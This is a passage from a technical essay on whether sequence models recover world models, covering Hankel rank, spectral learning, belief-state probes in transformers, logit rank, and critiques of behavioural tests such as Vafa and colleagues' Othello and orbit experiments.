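| 11 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/16 |

The third row is the second minus a quarter of the first. If (u, v) stands for u times the first row plus v times the second, then printing a 1 changes

(u, v) to (−v/4, u + v).

The probability of the string so far is u + v. Starting from (1, 0) and applying the rule five times gives (−1/8, 5/16), so the probability that the machine's first five symbols are all 1s is 3/16. This is correct, although the table contains no string of five 1s.

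Both kinds of model are closely related to weighted automata, which have a starting vector, one matrix per symbol, and a final vector that turns the result into a number. The smallest dimension of a weighted automaton equals the rank of its Hankel matrix. This theorem goes back to work by J. W. Carlyle and Azaria Paz and by Michel Fliess in the 1970s. It is the counterpart of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, with the number of linearly independent rows replacing the number of distinct rows.

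The first half of the proof resembles the argument for HMMs. In an automaton of dimension d, the prefix determines a vector of d numbers, the suffix determines another, and each entry of the Hankel matrix is their inner product, so the rank is at most d. Conversely, if the rank is r, there are r rows whose linear combinations give all the others. Adding a symbol to the end of each of their prefixes gives r new rows. Each new row is a linear combination of the original r, and the coefficients form the symbol's matrix, as in the example.

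A process can have a small rank and still need an HMM with infinitely many hidden states. Singh, James and Rudary cite an example of Jaeger's with rank 3. This is possible because a PSR's weights can be negative, whereas an HMM's transition probabilities cannot.

### What the sequences leave undecided

The hidden states give the two-state machine another set of coordinates. If a and b are the probabilities that the machine has printed the string so far and is now in A or B, respectively, then printing a 1 changes (a, b) to (a/2, (a + b)/2). Setting a = u + v/2 and b = v/2 turns this rule into the earlier one. The two descriptions give every string the same probability, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

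Any two weighted automata of the smallest possible dimension that compute the same function differ only by an invertible linear change of coordinates. The choice of axes is therefore arbitrary, whereas minimal DFAs for the same language can differ only in how their states are named.

The data determine which histories have the same state and which linear relations hold between states. For example, in any coordinates, the conditional state after 11 is 4/3 of the state after 1 minus 1/3 of the starting state. But distances and angles between states depend on the coordinates. This is one reason to use a linear probe to look for such states in a network, since the probe can undo any change of basis.

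### Learning the operators from data

Spectral learning estimates the operators from samples. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces and gives each a weight called a singular value. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prefixes and a set of suffixes, and estimate their Hankel matrix H from the frequencies in the data.
2. For each symbol a, estimate a second matrix Hₐ, whose entry for s and x is the probability of sax.
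3. Compute the SVD of H. Keep the k largest singular values and treat the rest as noise.
4. Let V hold the k directions, one per column, that describe how the rows of H vary. Multiplying a row by V compresses it to k numbers, which are the coordinates of the state.
5. Find the matrix Aₐ that best satisfies (HV)Aₐ = HₐV. This is the operator for a, because it takes the state of each prefix s to the state of sa.
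6. Compress the row of the empty prefix to get the starting state. Find the final vector ω by solving (HV)ω = h, where h is the column of H for the empty suffix.

For the three-by-three table above, the singular values are about 2.29, 0.23 and 0, which correctly suggests k = 2. If we estimated the entries from 1,000 runs of the machine, the last value would typically be about 0.01 instead of 0, still far below 0.23. *Reduced-Rank Hidden Markov Models* (2009) recommends choosing the dimension from the singular values in this way.

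Unlike L*, this method needs only samples. It also avoids a search for the hidden states that can get stuck at a poor solution. But a table without the right prefixes and suffixes can have too low a rank, and estimation errors can produce operators that give some strings negative probabilities.

An error as rare as the combination lock's would barely change the singular values, so any realistic cutoff would discard it as noise.

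### Belief states inside transformers

An optimal predictor of an HMM has to keep whatever information in the belief state affects future symbols. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained transformers represent the belief state. They trained one network on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. A linear map from the network's 64 final-layer activations to the belief states reproduced the fractal. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to the inputs before fitting, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

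In Mess3, different belief states always give different next-token probabilities, so the network might have represented only those probabilities. The same is true of the two-state machine, where the chance of being in B is twice the chance of a 0. A second process repeatedly prints two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It avoids this ambiguity because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for longer continuations.

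Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that a next-move test cannot detect.

The full pattern for this process appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all layers. The last layer can discard information that the next token doesn't depend on, so a last-layer probe like the one on the chess models can miss a state.

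Perfect prediction also does not require a linear representation. The paper mentions a transformer with hand-set parameters that solves the same task without one. The experiments also tested only whether the belief states were present, not whether the network used them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about the computation in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They found that attention carries out a partial version of belief updating, in parallel across positions instead of one symbol at a time.

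### When the rank overstates what a network needs

Later work shows that a network can reach the lowest possible loss with fewer dimensions than the smallest generating model has states, contrary to what Shai and colleagues expected. Suppose two independent copies of the two-state machine run side by side and a single token reports both outputs. The joint process has four hidden states and rank 4, but two numbers, the chance that each copy is in B, determine every prediction. Predictions are no longer linear in these numbers, because each joint probability is the product of one probability from each copy.

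*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger version with five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional state. The joint state varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate states for the five processes vary in 10. After training, about 10 dimensions explained 95% of the variation in the network's activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135 to explain as much.

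When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still began by representing their states separately and added dimensions later, although the simpler representation made their predictions worse. A low-dimensional representation can therefore be exact, or it can be a temporary one that omits some of the world's structure.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on processes that have finite rank but no finite HMM. One of these processes can be generated with a single quantum bit. The activations of both transformers and recurrent networks mapped linearly onto that process's finite-dimensional states. The networks ran on ordinary computers, and "quantum" refers only to the mathematics of the smallest known generator.

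### Belief states in large language models

More recent studies test models that were not trained on a simple HMM. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 tokens generated by 40 different HMMs. The models had to infer each process from the prompt, and their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Linear probes then recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

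As a baseline for these figures, probes also did surprisingly well on most processes when the prompt came from a simplified version with no memory, or with memory of only one token. Stronger evidence comes from two of the four families of processes, where the activations predicted the belief states better than the true next-token probabilities did. Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief state encoded in later layers with another, and the models' next-token predictions shifted to match. They could not establish whether the part of the belief state that matters only for tokens after the next one affects the models' later predictions.

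*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses data closer to ordinary training text. A language model wrote the text while the researchers steered its activations according to a hidden Markov chain. Transformers trained on this text also learned the chain's belief states.

All these studies need a process whose belief states someone can calculate. For Othello or chess, the equivalent of a belief state is largely the board position, which a player can work out exactly from the moves. For ordinary text, nobody knows the true states or the rank of the Hankel matrix.

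### Low rank in log-probabilities

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) measured a related rank without knowing the true process. They built a matrix with a row for each history h and a column for each pair of a future f and a token z. Each entry is a logit, which here means the log-probability of z after h followed by f, minus the average log-probability over all tokens.

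They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, mostly from Wikipedia, and kept 50 tokens for each future. The singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to

i^(−α).

The exponent α was about 0.536 for the language model OLMo-7b and slightly above ½ for most of the trained models. It was about 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1b.

If the exponent is above ½, some fixed rank achieves any given relative error, however large the matrix; if it is below ½, the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. The exponent here, 0.536, is only just above ½. If the power law continued forever, the error would shrink as rank^(−0.036), so halving it would take about 200 million times the rank. "Low rank" here means that the rank needed for a given error stays bounded as the matrix grows, not that a few dozen numbers summarize a history.

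The approximation is still useful for generating text. Golowich and colleagues expressed one prompt's row as a weighted combination of other prompts' rows, and generated 15-token continuations of that prompt by combining the model's logits after the other prompts. This worked better than giving the model only the last five tokens of context, and it worked to some extent even when the other prompts were random tokens.

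Their follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), gives an efficient algorithm for learning a model of approximately low logit rank by querying its logits. The proof requires the approximation error to fall as a large inverse power of the rank. In their measurements on a one-billion-parameter model, it fell only as about rank^(−0.1), so halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank.

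### Why the two ranks differ

Taking logarithms can destroy low rank. After n ≥ 1 consecutive 1s, the two-state machine's odds of printing a 0 are n to n + 2. If m more 1s follow, the log-odds become

log((n + m) / (n + m + 2)).

If a matrix of this form had finite rank, its values would follow a linear recurrence, meaning that each value is a fixed linear combination of the previous few. For large n, these log-odds are roughly −2/n, and no solution of a linear recurrence approaches zero at that rate. The logit rank is therefore infinite, although the Hankel rank is 2.

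The reverse can also happen. Imagine a machine that starts with even odds, doubles the odds of a 1 after every 1 and halves them after every 0. If d is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s, the log-odds after a history h and a future f are

(d(h) + d(f)) log 2.

This matrix has rank 2, but the Hankel matrix has infinite rank. The probability of a run of 1s is a product of terms 2^d/(1 + 2^d), with d rising by one at each step. Each longer run adds a new denominator, so its column cannot be a linear combination of the columns for shorter runs.

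Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has logit rank d or less exactly when a network can reproduce it by keeping d numbers and updating them linearly, with a matrix that depends on the latest token and the time step. The network turns these numbers into next-token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to add up to 1. A weighted automaton has no such nonlinear step, so the two ranks measure different things.

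Logits also cannot represent a forbidden move, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the true logit matrix does not exist for worlds with strict rules, such as Othello. A trained model's logit matrix exists only because the model gives illegal moves some small probability.

Neither rank shows that a model has recovered the right state. The uniform model of cumulative Connect-4 has a logit rank of zero, the lowest possible, because it ignores the history. Even a correct rank is not enough, because different worlds can have the same rank. The corridor and the prepaid meter that permits three steps, for example, both have Hankel rank 4. A tester who knows the true process therefore also has to compare the model's predictions with the true ones. If the true process is unknown, low rank shows only that the model's histories are related to one another in a simple way.

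### Worlds that respond to actions

The probabilities in a taxi route depend on both the streets and the driver's habits. A controlled model separates the two by treating turns as inputs, so a turn that drivers rarely choose no longer looks like one that the street network doesn't allow. In the controlled version of a PSR, a test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "go east, see a junction, go north, see a dead end". Its prediction is the probability of the observations if someone takes those actions.

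The theory carries over almost unchanged, except that the operators now depend on both an action and an observation. *Planning in POMDPs Using Multiplicity Automata* (2012) shows that the rank is still at most the number of hidden states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends belief states to agents that exchange information with one another.

The smallest controlled model may be hard to interpret, because its coordinates need not correspond to anything in the world. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies simplified world models for testing AI agents and finds a general trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

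Whether two histories count as the same state also depends on what an observer can do. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) considers observers with limited memory and a fixed number of steps. Two histories are equivalent if, however an observer in the chosen class acts, later observations have the same probabilities after both. Merging equivalent histories gives a unique smallest model for that class of observers.

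Nixon's main example is Tiger, a standard planning problem in which a tiger hides behind one of two doors. The agent can listen, which gives an unreliable clue, or open a door. With four steps there are 31 possible histories of observations, including the empty one. Observers that can choose a different action at each step divide these histories into 16 classes, and observers that must repeat one action divide them into 11.

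Counting histories seems to explain these numbers. There are 15 histories shorter than four steps, and the 16 full-length ones form a single class because nothing follows them. The first group of observers therefore seems to merge no other histories. For an observer that always listens, only the number of clues for each door matters, not their order, which gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 classes before the last step and one at the end.

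The exact model preserves the value of any goal defined by observations and actions, but not necessarily the value of goals that depend on hidden facts, such as Tiger's usual reward, which depends on where the tiger is. Planning with the exact model can also be slow. Planning over ten steps took about 1,200 seconds with the merged model and about one second with the original.

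## What matching behavior establishes about a world model

Suppose a model has passed every test so far. The argument from that record to the claim that it has a model of its world runs as follows:

1. The model and the world agreed on every sequence that the tester tried.
2. They therefore agree on all sequences.
3. The model's minimal automaton is therefore the same as the world's, apart from the names of the states.
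4. The network therefore computes those states and uses them to make its predictions.
5. Those states therefore represent the cells, streets or boards of the world.

Only the step from 2 to 3 follows from logic alone. Exact agreement means that the model and the world accept the same language, and each language has only one minimal automaton. The step from 1 to 2 generalizes from a sample, and no finite set of tests can justify it without an assumption about the model's size. The last two steps need other kinds of evidence.

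### From the automaton to the network

Step 4 has a short proof that follows the proof of the Myhill–Nerode theorem. A device that agrees exactly with the world must be in different configurations after histories from different classes, so its configuration determines the world's state. This is informative for a recurrent network, because the single vector it carries forward must separate all the classes. It means very little for a transformer, because the whole prefix remains available and determines the state before the network computes anything.

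The tic-tac-toe table described by Li and colleagues shows that agreement can require very little computation. The game has 549,946 possible move sequences, counting unfinished games, but they lead to only 5,478 boards. A table with one row per sequence would fully meet the definition of recovery, yet it would hold about a hundred separate, unconnected rows for the average board. No finite table can cover a world with infinitely many sequences, but the corridor device that counts the moves again covers one such world without ever storing a cell.

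*Are AI language models scientific models of language?* (Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) draws the same distinction, arguing that language models are good scientific models of language to the extent that they capture its modal structure (roughly, what is possible in it), even if they do not reveal its mechanisms. A sequence model that agrees with its world on sequences likewise agrees with it about what is possible.

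Step 5 has a different problem, because a lift in a four-storey building has the same automaton as the four-cell corridor if L means down and R means up. A model trained on walks has recovered the lift just as well as the corridor, and no further sequence could make its states represent cells rather than floors.

Trace-level agreement doesn't show that the probabilities match, since a walker who rarely turns back can produce the same sequences as one who often does. It also doesn't distinguish states whose differences never affect the rest of the recorded sequence, such as two finished Othello games with different scores.

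### Which facts carry over

Someone who has established step 3 may want to use the model to answer questions about the world, such as who is winning or how far a taxi still has to drive. Let f be a quantity defined on the true states. It carries over to the model's minimal automaton only if

f(p) = f(q) whenever Lᵂ(p) = Lᵂ(q),

which means that f has a single value on each Nerode class. If it does, each state of the minimal automaton can take the value of its class. If it doesn't, some pair of histories allows exactly the same continuations but has different values of f, and the set of sequences the model accepts cannot show which value is right.

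If a model's behavior matches the taxi world's, its state determines the smallest number of moves to the destination, because the shortest legal continuation determines that number. Its state may not determine the distance in metres. Two intersections whose only exits lead east to the same place are equivalent for most destinations, but one of the two blocks could be twice as long as the other. In Othello, the state of a matching model determines the number of legal moves but not the winner.

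A property can have one value per class even if the sequences don't contain that value. Each cell of the corridor has its own class, so each class has one temperature, but someone can assign temperatures to the states only if they have measured the cells and know which state matches which cell.

### Training a model on a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues test what a trained model learns from a little new data. When many rules fit the data, a learner tends to favour some of them, and this tendency is its inductive bias. They argue that a model that has learned the states of a world should favour rules that depend only on the state. Their inductive-bias probe is the random-labelling experiment in which networks tended to group corridor cells by their legal moves. Each round trains a fresh copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, rather than training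 a classifier on its activations. After 100 rounds, the probe compares the copies' predictions for pairs of other sequences.

The same-state score measures how often two sequences leading to the same state get the same label. The different-state score measures how often sequences leading to different states get different labels. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The scores resemble compression and distinction, but they describe a learner rather than a fixed set of predictions.

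For Othello, Vafa and colleagues used reordered openings of ten moves that all reach one board, so a network could not succeed merely by noticing that two sequences contain the same moves. They compared networks trained on 20 million games with untrained copies. In a separate test, they trained the networks to predict whether a board has more black or white discs. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the untrained network and the second for the trained one:

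| Network | Same-state score | Different-state score | Accuracy on disc majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23, 0.63 | 0.99, 0.80 | 76%, 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.61 | 79%, 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 | 75%, 96% |
| Mamba | 0.30, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.73 | 82%, 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.69 | 82%, 97% |

The trained networks' top predictions were legal 99.2% to 99.9% of the time, yet none came close to 1 on both scores. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. That conclusion is too strong because, as the last column shows, learning to predict moves helped every network with a question about the board, and it helped the transformer most.

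The paper also reports that networks with better scores transfer better, but it gives only the size of each correlation, not its sign. It combines the two scores by dividing the same-state score by one minus the different-state score. Recalculating the correlations from the paper's tables for all ten networks reproduces the reported sizes for accuracy on the three transfer tasks (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96), but all three are negative, meaning that networks with a higher combined score tended to do worse. One outlier, the untrained RNN, accounts for much of this, but the correlations stay negative without it. These results therefore do not support the claim that the probe predicts transfer.

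The scores also depend on the amount of new data. When the number of labelled examples rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's same-state score fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its different-state score rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

The paper's best-known experiment concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

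F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and used a program that searches for formulas to describe its predictions. On five samples the program found five different formulas, one of which was

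F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

which contains neither the distance nor the other mass. A simple method that received the true masses and distances led to Newton's law on all five.

Vafa and colleagues interpret this as the network applying a different law to each sample. But the five samples are random draws from one test set, and the same network made all the predictions. More likely, no short formula fitted the predictions well, so the search returned whatever happened to fit each draw.

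A model that predicts orbits also may not represent the force on a planet. In the main simulation, the planets do not affect one another and the sun hardly moves, so a planet's mass makes almost no difference to its orbit. A light planet and a heavy one can follow nearly the same path while the forces on them differ a thousandfold. A model could therefore predict orbits perfectly without representing mass.

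This doesn't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the effect of the mass. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion of both bodies does reveal the masses. The formula search still returned an incorrect formula, m₁/eʳ.

### Why agreement doesn't guarantee transfer

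In the corridor, a model can be right about every sequence and still generalize badly. Suppose cell 3 is wet, and a learner must infer this from four labelled walks: the empty walk and R end somewhere dry, while RR and RRLR end somewhere wet. If the model stores the current cell, the learner can attach "wet" to cell 3, which labels every route correctly. If the model keeps separate counts of Rs and Ls, the examples also fit the rule "wet after two or more Rs", which wrongly makes RRL wet. If the model is a table, the learner can't use the label for one row to infer the label for any other.

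All three devices make the same predictions about legal moves (up to the table's length limit). This agreement determines which states exist, but how a network learns something new also depends on how it represents those states. It might represent the cell in a form that is easy to use for choosing moves but hard to use for anything else. It might also group cells by their legal moves, as trained networks tend to, in which case a label for cell 2 will easily spread to cell 3. The taxi model's activations contain both this kind of grouping and an accurate map, so the grouping does not rule out the map.

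### Reading a world from an agent's choices

A sequence model gives a probability for every move, whereas an agent shows only the action it picks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that we can still work out how the world works from an agent's choices if the agent is competent at enough different goals.

Their theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state, and its choice depends only on the history and the goal. A goal of depth n is a series of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such series. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then for n > 1 its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition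 probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method gives the agent either-or goals and observes which option it pursues. Suppose the agent is in a slippery corridor where a step to the right succeeds with an unknown probability p and otherwise leaves it in place. It must try the step n times, and its first move commits it to either at most k successes or more than k. A perfect agent picks the likelier option. If p is 0.8 and n is 100, its choice switches when k reaches about 80, which reveals p to within roughly 1/n. An imperfect agent can choose wrongly only when the two options are almost equally likely, which adds an error of roughly δ/√n. For small δ and large n, the theorem's error has the same two terms.

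With P = 0.8 and n = 101, the general bound is 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one that succeeds half as often as possible. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound is about 0.0045, more than four times the event's probability, so even a perfect agent for goals of this depth could represent the event as impossible.

If every transition is certain, P is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. Transitions in this report's worlds are certain, but most of these worlds break the theorem's assumption that every state can be reached from every other. The walker cannot leave the corridor's reject state, and no move leads out of a finished game. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the states directly, which gives them information that a tester of sequence models lacks. Their theorem recovers the transitions between known states but does not discover the states.

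The depth of the agent's goals also matters. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step, its choices place no limits on any transition probability. Choosing one action over another shows which is more likely to achieve the goal, but not how likely either is to do so.

In their experiment, with 20 states and five actions, the agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about the agent's failure rate. The recovered model's average error still fell roughly as 1/√n when the agent learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to the conditions in its title and requires only goals that combine two subgoals at a time.

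Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A table listing an action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, so the gap at step 4 remains. The method can also miss an accurate world model if the agent plans poorly. Such an agent could fail at too many goals for the bound to apply, although a probe might still find the model, much as the taxi model's activations revealed a map that its routes did not show.

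### What should count as having a world model

Vafa and colleagues stop at step 3. They define recovery by sequences alone, and in a later paper they add that the insides of large networks are hard to interpret and may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. Li and colleagues object that the tic-tac-toe table meets this definition, and that disputes about world models are usually about how a system works. A defender of the behavioral standard can answer that a model which agrees with the world on every sequence cannot fail on any input, so its mechanism makes no difference to anyone who uses it to predict sequences. This answer is sound if agreement is complete, but nobody can observe complete agreement in a large world. When only some sequences have been tested, the mechanism is one of the few grounds for expecting the model to be right about the rest. The mechanism also matters to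 anyone who plans to train the model on something new.

Li and colleagues require a simple function from activations to a picture of the world, and they add conditions that exclude trivial cases. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute the same picture from the raw input. It is "emergent" only if no such function could compute it from the output. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of what the network does. The corridor fails the first condition because the cell number is a linear function of the moves in the input, so a successful linear probe for the cell is no evidence of what the network learned. An Othello board meets that condition because the colour of a disc depends on the order of the moves in a way that no linear function captures.

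Richens and colleagues suspect that the causal condition is circular. An experimenter edits the supposed state and checks that behavior changes as if the world had changed, but they argue that expecting a sensible response to such edits already assumes that the agent has a causal model. This concern is less serious because the experiment can give a negative result. The one-layer Othello network had a readable board, but its moves did not follow the edits. A harder problem is that the definition depends on which functions count as simple. Linear probes for black and white discs failed on a network whose board was linearly readable when described in other terms. Li and colleagues accept that researchers must choose the class of functions in advance, and that a network which fits the definition only approximately may be combining a world model with heuristics.

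Philosophers studying minds reached a similar view. Many theories hold that a set of internal states represents a set of things when relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that such mirroring is too easy to find, and that it can help to fix what a state represents only if the system uses it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides use into two conditions. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and its success at a task must depend on how well those relations match the world. In an example Williams takes from Shea, slight differences in colour between a person's neurons might happen to mirror something in the environment, but they fail the first condition because no process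 in the brain responds to them.

Beckmann and colleagues claim that the taxi model meets both requirements they take from this literature, isomorphism and exploitation, and they cite the teleportation test as evidence of exploitation. That test changes which intersection is active, so on its own it might show only that the model has a detector for each intersection. According to Artiga (2026), proponents of structural accounts think the mechanisms they describe differ significantly from detectors. The better evidence is the experiment in which an intersection and a move together usually activated the correct next intersection, because it concerns the relations between intersections.

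Williams's second condition concerns what the states refer to. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard of it, a language model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about which word people are likely to write next. Williams holds that success depends on what the training rewarded, and next-token training rewards only predicting the word. Similarly, if the city closed a street but the training rides stayed the same, the taxi model would lose nothing in training by continuing to use that street. On this account, its states may refer primarily to patterns in the rides rather than to streets. One could reply that the rides have these patterns only because of the streets, so a model that matches one also matches the other. That is true as long as the two agree, but sequences from that period cannot show which one the states refer to.

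Beckmann and colleagues prefer to drop the yes-or-no question and measure separately how well a network represents the streets, locates itself among them and heads for its destination. The drawback is that every network then gets some score on each ability, and no score settles whether anyone should rely on the network. Recovery, by contrast, is a definite claim about every sequence. But the separate measures can locate a fault, which a verdict of "not recovered" cannot. For example, among the random-walk taxi models, the smaller ones made fewer illegal moves than the large one because they lost track of the taxi less often, even though their maps were no better on most measures.

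An evaluator can still set a pass mark based on the model's intended use. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes the view that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. By that standard, the random-walk taxi model might be good enough for rides of a few blocks but not for crossing Manhattan.
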